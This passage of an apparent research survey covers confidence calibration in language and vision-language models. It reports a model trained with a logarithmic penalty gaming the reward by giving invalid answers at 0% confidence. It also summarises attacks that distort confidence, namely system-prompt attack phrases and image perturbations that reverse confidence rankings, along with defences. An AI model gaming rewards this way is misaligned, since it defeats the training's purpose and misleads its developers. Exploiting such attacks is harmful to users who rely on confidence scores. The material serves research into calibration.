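Obadinma and Zhu tested defences against attack phrases added to the system prompt. They borrowed these defences from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

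Two of the defences try to break the attack by altering the prompt. One paraphrases it, and the other averages the results from several slightly scrambled copies. Both also changed the model's stated confidence when there was no attack, because stated confidence is very sensitive to the wording of the instructions. Scrambling changed Llama-3-8B's confidence on 72% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the dataset and how the prompt asked for confidence.

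Filters had the opposite problem. They left most clean prompts alone but missed many attacks. A filter that rejects improbable text caught 86% to 100% of the attack phrases made of disconnected words, but 0% to 75% of the fluent ones. A gibberish detector caught none of the fluent phrases in five of nine tests on Llama-3-8B.

### How often such inputs occur

Attack experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Obadinma and Zhu searched for edits that worked, typically making about ten attempts per success, whereas a user who makes a typing error submits one version of the question. Tests of conversational pressure are also scripted, so they don't measure how many real users apply such pressure. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), for example, the user pushes for the same answer three times in a row, under 13 conditions that include appeals to authority and displays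 of despair.

The frequency of altered inputs matters a great deal in ordinary use. If 1% of questions contain an alteration that lowers accuracy by 40 points and leaves confidence unchanged, the gap between average confidence and accuracy over all questions changes by only 0.4 points, which an ordinary calibration test would be unlikely to detect. But a small average change is little reassurance when an attacker chooses the questions, because the altered 1% may be the ones that matter most.

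## Questions about images

Blurred, dark and heavily compressed photographs are common in ordinary use, though altered text may be rare. Papers use the term "vision-language models" for two families of models that handle images but compute confidence differently. Image-text matching models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, pick the best label for a picture from a list. Question-answering models, such as GPT-4 with vision, write a reply to a question about a picture.

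### Confidence in a matching model

CLIP converts the picture into a list of numbers and does the same for each candidate label, written as a phrase like "a photo of a cat". It computes a similarity between −1 and 1 for the picture and each label, multiplies it by 100, and turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. If a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to "cat", 0.26 to "fox" and 0.24 to "dog", the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Removing "fox" from the candidate labels raises the confidence in "cat" to 98%. The probabilities still add up to 1 when the right label is missing.

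The first studies are now dated because they tested models from before 2025. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), compared accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with accuracy on other natural images, such as sketches. The gap was up to 75% smaller for CLIP than for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 84 CLIP models on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, and found that they were not consistently better calibrated than other classifiers. Both the source and the amount of training data affected calibration. Filtering the training data for quality improved accuracy but not calibration.

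### Classes outside the fine-tuning set

Developers often adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with numbers learned from a few labelled pictures per class. The tuned model can still label classes that were not in the tuning set. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across seven tuning methods and 11 datasets, tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes they were tuned on and overconfident on new ones. The table gives ECE for one of the methods on ImageNet.

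| | Tuned classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| After tuning | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| After tuning, with temperature scaling fitted on the tuned classes | 0.019 | 0.039 |

In this example, temperature scaling harmed calibration on the new classes, but tuning did not. The model was underconfident on the tuned classes, so scaling raised its confidence on all classes, including the new ones, where its confidence was already about right.

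Whether a model becomes overconfident or underconfident also depends on the tuning method. On photographs of car models, *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that one method, CoOp, stayed well calibrated on the classes used for tuning but became overconfident on new ones. Another, KgCoOp, became underconfident on the classes used for tuning but stayed well calibrated on new ones.

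Wang and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the labels. After tuning, the model tended to be more confident in a new label the further the numbers representing it lay from those of the tuned classes. They therefore lowered confidence according to this distance, which they could compute from the class names without pictures of the new classes. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, changed the tuning itself. They rewarded the model for scoring the right label above its closest rival by a large and consistent margin, and kept the average and spread of the numbers representing the labels close to those in the original CLIP. The first change alone could make overconfidence on new classes worse, because it also widened the lead of wrong labels. Together, the two changes reduced ECE on both tuned and new classes.

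"New" here means new to the tuning data. CLIP's pretraining data probably included pictures of many of these cars, flowers and foods, so the tests measure how tuning affects calibration on classes the model may have already learned in pretraining.

### Underconfidence can hide the effect of a shift

Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration got worse as pictures were more heavily damaged. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that this no longer holds for some newer image classifiers, which, unlike CLIP, have a fixed list of categories. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt got 86.2% right with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer got 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

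The shift also affected the newer networks. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 90%. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80% without changing its confidence, the two will match. If somebody had first recalibrated the classifier to 90% confidence, the same shift would leave it overconfident by 10 points. Something like this happened to EVA, one of the newer networks. At the two highest levels of image damage, temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

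Such a correction didn't help models for satellite images either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling fitted on clear images left ECE under heavy cloud at 0.403, compared with 0.400 without it. Replacing the output layer with one based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud.

Results on ImageNet may also not hold for specialist images. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, an older design that processes a picture in small patches, were better calibrated than transformers on four sets of medical images, regardless of generation.

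### Damaged pictures and stated confidence

A model that answers questions about images can give its confidence in the same ways as a text model, and most studies use stated confidence. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, April 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with random noise, blur or JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The test used 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks.

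Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but the models' stated confidence fell much less and mostly stayed between 80% and 100%. As a result, ECE rose on the hard questions for all three models and every kind of damage. On the easy questions, the rise was clear mainly for Claude and Gemini on noisy pictures. The models sometimes mistook noisy pictures for pointillist paintings.

Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, and GPT-4V, which refused most often on the hard questions, had the lowest ECE. Refusing can lower a model's ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 60 right. If it instead refuses 20 of them, including only two it would have got right, it gets 58 of the remaining 80 right, and its overconfidence falls from 30 percentage points to 17.5. Comparing the models only on questions that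 all three answered would show how much of GPT-4V's advantage came from refusals.

On the counting tasks, the models had to give a 95% confidence interval for the true number. Their intervals usually contained it less than a quarter of the time, even on undamaged pictures. The study collected over 3,700 answers to only 78 questions, and all three models are now obsolete.

### The same problem as a picture and as text

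In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, a larger comparison published in May 2025, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues measured models' stated confidence on several benchmarks, including MathVista, which has mathematical questions about pictures. They also used IsoBench, which presents the same problem as a picture or as text, for example as a graph or as its equation.

| Model | MathVista accuracy | MathVista ECE | IsoBench ECE, picture | IsoBench ECE, text |
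|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50.0% | 0.242 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 48.5% | 0.388 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 46.7% | 0.474 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.9% | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49.9% | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.200 |

Every model in the table except o3 was worse calibrated when the problem came as a picture. Putting the whole question inside the image instead of typing it also worsened calibration, even for o3 and o4-mini.

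The two best-calibrated models, o3 and o4-mini, can use images within their chain of reasoning, and Xuan and colleagues attribute their better calibration to this ability. Accuracy can't explain o3's advantage on MathVista, since all five models got about half the questions right. But o3 and o4-mini both come from OpenAI, which hasn't published how it trained them, so the cause could be some other difference in training. On MathVista, o4-mini's ECE is also closer to GPT-4.1's than to o3's.

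The study also covered video, using 32 frames from each clip. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.9% on questions about what a video showed and 40.8% on questions that required applying its content to a new problem. Its ECE rose from 0.225 to 0.549. If it was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence was about 97% on the first kind of question and 96% on the second. On the second kind, o3 was about as accurate (41.7%) but had an ECE of only 0.092.

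### Sound reasoning from a misread picture

A model's confidence may stay high when it misreads an image because that confidence reflects its reasoning and not its reading of the image. Suppose a model misreads a bar in a chart as 80 instead of 30, then correctly calculates a percentage from it and explains the calculation fluently. If the model has a 60% chance of reading the chart correctly and a 95% chance of reasoning correctly from a correct reading, it has about a 57% chance of reaching the right answer by reading and reasoning correctly. A confidence based on the reasoning alone would be 95%.

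*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) describes this failure and blames training that rewards right answers but penalises confident mistakes no more than hesitant ones. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to a related cause: when the visual evidence is weak, a model may rely on what usually appears in similar text and report an object that isn't there.

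On IsoBench's mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with pictures. It got 60.3% of the picture versions right, so its average confidence on them was probably about 96%. The problems were the same in both formats, so the most likely explanation is that the model misread many pictures and stayed confident. A more direct test would be to give the model correct and incorrect descriptions of the same picture and check whether its confidence changed.

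Both groups tried to make confidence depend on image quality. Zhao and colleagues added noise to the object being asked about and trained models to state lower confidence when there was more noise. But they based the target confidence on the amount of noise, not on how often answers were right at that noise level.

Cui and colleagues rewarded models for being more confident on a clean picture than on a damaged copy, and on right answers than on wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, this gave an ECE of 0.270 on clean pictures and 0.294 on severely damaged ones, compared with 0.323 and 0.340 under ordinary reinforcement learning. The improvement was about the same on both, so the model became better calibrated in general without becoming more sensitive to damage. The test was also mild, since severe damage lowered accuracy only from 63.0% to 61.8% with ordinary training. This suggests that many of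 the multiple-choice questions didn't depend on fine detail.

### Separate scores for perception and reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to give two confidences. It first describes the picture and states a visual confidence v, then reasons about the question and states a reasoning confidence r. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

2vr / (v + r)

With v = 0.3 and r = 0.9, this formula gives 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average, so one low score has more influence. The formula is a convenient rule, not a probability calculation. If v were the chance of reading the picture correctly and r the chance of then reasoning correctly, the chance of doing both would be their product, 0.27.

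Training v is difficult because nobody has labelled which descriptions are right. Instead of labels, Xiao and colleagues hide 80% of the picture and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. They combine this measure with how certain the model was of each word to get a score, which had an AUROC of 0.746 for predicting whether another model, Gemini 3 Pro, would judge a description correct.

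The table compares the original Qwen3-VL-4B with two trained versions. RLCR, an earlier method, trains a single stated confidence using the Brier score. The first three rows are averages over 13 benchmarks. The last two give average confidence on DynaMath, a set of math questions about pictures, first with the pictures and then without them.

| | Original model | RLCR | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
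| Accuracy | 51.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| ECE | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| AUROC | 0.524 | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| Confidence with picture | 92.6% | 93.7% | 83.4% |
| Confidence without picture | 69.8% | 53.2% | 21.8% |

The original model was almost 70% confident about pictures it had never received. VL-Calibration reduced this to 22%, but a missing picture is much easier to notice than a misread one. Xiao and colleagues also checked for misreadings, which are closer to the real problem, by labelling 1,000 responses by hand. They found that the original model's visual confidence was high whether or not it had read the picture correctly, while the trained model's was substantially lower after misreadings.

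Most of the gain came from training the visual score directly. When Xiao and colleagues split the confidence into two scores but kept RLCR's training signal, ECE fell only from 0.167 to 0.164.

The gains on less familiar benchmarks were uneven. On MMMU-Pro, a difficult exam in many subjects, the trained 4B model still had an ECE of 0.335, almost the same as the strongest earlier method's 0.340. On A-OKVQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its ECE was 0.017, but the original model's was already 0.022. The 8B model did better on MMMU-Pro, where its ECE fell to 0.220, compared with 0.357 for the strongest earlier method.

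### Whether the answer determines the confidence

Changing a picture can alter a model's confidence without altering its answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, from August 2026, tested this on four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three benchmarks. An attacker who knew which answers were right made small changes to the pictures that left every answer identical word for word but reversed how confidence ranked right and wrong answers. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the median AUROC of seven confidence measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 on the original pictures and at most 0.09 on the altered ones. An attacker without this knowledge still pushed the AUROC of the two measures tested below 0.5.

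A model's confidence can reasonably vary while its answer stays the same. A model that answers "cat" for both a sharp and a blurred photograph, for example, should be less confident about the blurred one. It is worrying, however, that the ranking reversed when the pictures had hardly changed to the human eye.

The study also makes the stronger claim that none of the measures it tested was both informative and hard to manipulate. The researchers decided in advance that a counterexample would need an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and would have to rank answers on ordinary pictures better than the answers' wording alone would allow. None of the measures they trained to resist the attack passed, although the closest reached 0.536. Having a second model judge the answers helped only while the attacker had no access to that model.

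With long answers, however, some trained measures stayed above chance on two of the four models. The main results exclude stated confidence and agreement confidence. The attack also requires full access to the model's internals, and changes designed for one model did not work well on others. The attack shows how far confidence can be pushed on purpose, but not how often blur, noise or poor light would reverse the ranking by accident.

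## Training a model to state its confidence, then testing it elsewhere

Developers can train an overconfident model to state its confidence more accurately, using questions with known answers. Unlike rules fitted after training, such as temperature scaling, this can also improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. But the training questions cover only some subjects, and a model that learns to state accurate confidence in its trivia answers may not do so in mathematics.

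### Early experiments, 2022

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this with a trivia classifier. They sampled 30 answers to each question from a model with 52 billion parameters. If 20 were right, for example, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the question alone.

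One version was trained only on trivia. Another was also trained on arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a task that involves predicting the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, wider training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
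| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained classifier gave low confidence to nearly every question, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Wider training fixed this, but the wider training data included LAMBADA. Only the GSM8K row shows how wider training affects an entirely new task. Ranking improved there, though the low Brier scores mean little because the model got most of the problems wrong.

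The trivia-trained classifier was mostly underconfident on other tasks, including GSM8K. After training on a wider range of data, it was overconfident on GSM8K. Distribution shift therefore doesn't always cause overconfidence, and lowering confidence on everything unfamiliar would sometimes make calibration worse.

Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether such a classifier learns about its own model or only about which questions are hard. They trained classifiers for two models with different pretraining data. On the 650 trivia questions that only the first model got right, its classifier averaged 46% confidence and the second model's classifier averaged 41%. On the 826 that only the second model got right, the first model's classifier averaged 41% and the second's averaged 48%. Each classifier had learned only a little that was specific to its own model.

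In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write its confidence as a number, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on problems with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The problems with several right answers were much easier for GPT-3, and its confidence on them was too low, but its Brier score of 0.220 was still better than the 0.341 from a constant confidence fitted to the training problems. On multiplication and division, the constant had about the same Brier score (0.153, against GPT-3's 0.155) and less than half the calibration error.

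### A reward for calibrated confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting doubt gets none.

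Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for miscalibration. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model also states a confidence q. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

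p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, its expected reward is 0.49 when it states 70% and 0.45 when it states 90%. A model that states its true chance has an expected reward of p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

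Some other penalties for miscalibration lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial guessing game. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the Brier penalty guessed correctly 34% of the time. But on real questions, training with the logarithmic penalty did not cause this problem.

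The proof shows only what the reward encourages on the training questions. A model could earn the maximum reward on them by learning which trivia questions it tends to get wrong, even if that knowledge doesn't help with chemistry.

### RLCR on other datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make some answers uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, everyday knowledge and mathematics.

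| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the other datasets, RLCR kept nearly all of its ranking ability, and its ECE was less than half that of ordinary reinforcement learning. But its ECE was still seven times as high as on HotpotQA, where it was trained, so its excellent calibration there was a poor guide to its calibration on other data.

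The average also hides large differences between datasets. RLCR's ECE was 0.06 on TriviaQA, where the model got 61% right, but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second, a difference of only about 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. This is the hard-easy effect again, and the good result on TriviaQA may be largely due to that dataset's moderate difficulty.

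Ordinary reinforcement learning did better on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09. The resulting model was at least 85% confident in almost every answer, and on this dataset it happened to be right 91% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance for telling right answers from wrong ones.

RLCR also prompts the model to write an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, the model's ECE on the other datasets was 0.26 instead of 0.21. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the improvement came from the reward. RLCR gave similar results with OLMo 2 and Qwen3, whose ECEs on the other datasets were 0.20 and 0.17.

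Training on mathematics produced a similar gap, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. A version first trained on examples of written analysis had a lower ECE on other subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy there was only 44%, compared with 51% for plain RLCR. It often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding an instruction not to do this raised its accuracy to 50%.

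### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) have the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and the training target is the share of its sampled attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Evaluation uses the second estimate.

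The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and retrained RLCR under the same conditions. The "swapped" version exchanges the two targets. The "before only" version, based on an earlier method, states a single confidence before reasoning. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, GPQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
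|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, swapped | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B, before only | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR on every dataset, but at 30 billion parameters another method had a lower ECE than CALIBER on SimpleQA, at 0.374. The table also shows that calibration on the training subject predicts little about calibration on other subjects. The ECEs of the three 30B methods are within 0.007 of each other on mathematics but range from 0.399 to 0.756 on SimpleQA.

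The "before only" model shows how this can happen. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.508, so its confidence carried almost no information about which answers were right. It seems to have given nearly every question about 80% confidence. That was well calibrated on mathematics, where it got 83% of the problems right, but far too high on SimpleQA, where it got 5% right.

At 7 billion parameters, CALIBER improved the model's overall level of confidence more than its ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC on the three new datasets was within 0.02 of RLCR's. At 30 billion, CALIBER's ranking was clearly better than RLCR's on GPQA and TriviaQA, but it also got 58% of the GPQA questions right, compared with 43% for RLCR, so the two methods differed in more than confidence. On SimpleQA, both CALIBER models were still overconfident by 30 to 40 points.

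### Rewards that compare answers with each other

A user who wants to accept only very reliable answers needs more than low ECE. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated but never states more than 90% confidence. Any group of answers selected by a confidence threshold will have an expected error rate of at least 10%, so a user who wants 5% or less can't accept any of them. If the model could split its 90% answers into two equal groups, with 97% and 83% confidence, while staying calibrated, the user could accept the first group.

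Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that RLCR fails in this way because it compares each confidence only with whether that answer is correct, and that this pushes confidence towards 0 or 1. However, the expected reward derived above does not favour extreme numbers for uncertain answers. Their RLCR model did state mostly round numbers, such as 0.8 and 0.9, which gave many answers the same confidence.

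Their method, CARE, pools 384 answers to different questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of several error rates, such as 5%, it finds the confidence threshold that accepts the most answers without exceeding that rate. It rewards the model for placing right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and the reward grows with distance from the threshold. Further rewards encourage the model to use more varied confidence scores. The table gives the largest share of questions Qwen2.5-7B can answer while keeping errors to 5%.

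| Trained on | Tested on | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| HotpotQA | Other datasets | 12.3% | 23.6% |

CARE allowed many more answers, but much of the gain disappeared on unfamiliar data. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, trained on HotpotQA, CARE got 5.0% on the other datasets, worse than RLCR's 7.8%.

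These figures are also better than a user could expect, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose each threshold using the correct answers to the test questions. The figures measure how well confidence identifies the most reliable answers, but not whether a threshold set on HotpotQA would keep errors to 5% on another dataset.

### Classifiers that read internal activations

Another approach leaves the model's answers unchanged and trains a classifier on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The activations might contain information about errors that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect.

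Damani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. After training on mathematics, its AUROC was 0.65 on mathematics and 0.53, close to chance, on other subjects. After training on HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 elsewhere, a small drop because it ranked answers poorly even on HotpotQA.

Its calibration also varied widely. On CommonsenseQA, the HotpotQA-trained classifier had an ECE of 0.81, although the model got 91% of the questions right. The classifier's average confidence must therefore have been about 10%.

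A much larger classifier, a complete language model that read the question and the written solution, fell from an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics to 0.55 on other subjects, so reading activations was not the only cause of poor transfer. When trained on HotpotQA, RLCR transferred better than either classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty, its confidence must be adjusted as its answers improve during training, or one network learns both to answer and to state its confidence. Their experiments partly support the first explanation but don't distinguish between the other two.

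### Two signals in trained confidence

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from this kind of training. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, without written reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), MedMCQA and a set of arithmetic problems. Entire topics, such as ophthalmology, appeared only in the test data.

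For each question, they compared the trained confidence with two quantities. The first is accuracy, defined here as the probability the model gives to the correct option. The second is output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour. With M options and probabilities pₖ,

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

It is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. It therefore resembles agreement confidence, but is calculated directly from the probabilities instead of from repeated samples. In this example, option A is correct.

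| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Although the training target was always accuracy, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence formed a U shape when plotted against accuracy. It was high on questions the model reliably got right, lower where the model's probabilities were spread out, and high again on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was far lower.

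On arithmetic, the same model's confidence had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy, compared with 0.84 for consistency. The test problems were multiplications by a one-digit number. The training data did not include this exact type, but it did include multiplications by larger numbers and additions of one-digit numbers.

Testing every trained model on every dataset helped explain the difference. Yax and colleagues took the correlation between confidence and accuracy and subtracted the correlation between confidence and consistency. A positive result means that confidence follows accuracy more closely than it follows consistency.

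| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All datasets | −0.13 |

When models were trained on arithmetic, their stated confidence tracked their accuracy on arithmetic, but on other subjects it tracked the consistency of their answers. When models were trained on the other subjects, their confidence tracked consistency even on arithmetic. Models therefore don't simply know their own accuracy on arithmetic. They seem to need training on very similar questions before their confidence tracks it.

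The order of learning also supports this. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence first came to follow consistency on both training and test questions. With more training, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but still followed consistency on the test questions. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions and very similar ones, while the general skill they learned was recognizing how consistent their own answers were.

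Yax and colleagues also tested whether the classifier was simply reading the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer's output. They retrained everything with the classifier attached halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on the medical and general questions, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the last layer.

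The evidence that similarity to the training data matters is good but not conclusive. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency as they became less similar to the training questions, with a correlation of 0.49. But the arithmetic problems are very similar to each other and unlike everything else in the study, so they may account for much of this correlation. Varying the similarity within medicine alone would be a better test. The models were also fairly small, and the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

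### Errors the model makes every time

Output consistency is a useful guide to accuracy when a model's consistent answers are usually right. Suppose its highly consistent answers are right 90% of the time on the training subjects but only 60% of the time in a new field. A classifier that uses only consistency would give these answers 90% confidence in both cases, and no confidence threshold could separate the right ones from the wrong ones in the new field.

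Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case there may be no internal signal that distinguishes them. This could easily happen with a common misconception, or with a fact that has changed since the training data ended. The absence of a signal is still a hypothesis, because a classifier trained on other data might find one that theirs missed.

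Repeated sampling detects a different kind of error, which is overconfidence in answers that contradict each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from the RLCR model and added up its confidence in the different answers. If only one answer can be right, the sum should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets. Comparing samples can't expose a wrong answer that appears in all of them.

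None of these studies measured whether RLCR or its successors lower a model's confidence in such repeated errors. Researchers could test this by sampling 20 answers to each question in a new subject, then comparing the model's confidence in right and wrong answers on the questions where all 20 agree. If confidence were no lower for the wrong answers, the training would have taught the model to recognise when it is undecided, but not when it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

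## Whether recalibration fitted on one dataset works on another

Recalibration takes less compute than training and works on models that a developer can't retrain. But the size of the correction depends on the dataset used to fit it, and a different dataset may need a larger or smaller one.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from the source dataset with 90% confidence and gets 75 right. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers its confidence to 75%, which removes the calibration error and reduces the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. On a second dataset, the model's answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The same scaling makes them underconfident by 15 points and raises the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.1125, an increase equal to the reduction on the source dataset.

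A rule that lowers 90% confidence to 75% would still help on any dataset where answers at 90% are right less than 82.5% of the time, because 75% is then closer to the actual accuracy. In general, lowering a confidence by d points helps if the model is overconfident at that level by more than d/2. A correction fitted on one dataset can therefore be the wrong size for another and still help, as long as it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should be.

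### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling fits one number, and Platt scaling fits two. It converts a confidence c into log-odds, ℓ = log(c / (1 − c)), and then computes the new confidence as

1 / (1 + exp(−(aℓ + b)))

In Platt scaling, the slope a spreads the confidences out or draws them together, and b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling of right-or-wrong confidence is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. It leaves 50% unchanged and can't move a confidence across 50%, whereas Platt scaling can. Both methods keep the answers in the same order of confidence if a is positive.

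Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw confidence should never get a lower corrected one. It starts with the observed accuracy at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels that are out of order. Suppose equal numbers of source answers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence have accuracies of 50%, 70%, 60% and 80%. The middle two are out of order, so both become 65%. The result is a step function that can follow almost any rising curve, but answers on the same step lose their ranking because they all get the same confidence.

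### Why a more flexible rule can transfer worse

A flexible recalibration rule can learn the model's accuracy on the source dataset, which may differ from its accuracy elsewhere. Suppose a model gets 30% of the source questions right, and its confidences are all above 50% but unrelated to which answers are right. Platt scaling sets its slope to zero and gives every answer a confidence of 30%. Temperature scaling can only lower the confidences towards 50%. If the model then gets 80% of the target questions right, Platt scaling's confidences are 50 points too low, while temperature scaling's are at most about 30 points too low.

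| Rule | Confidence given | Brier score on source | Brier score on target |
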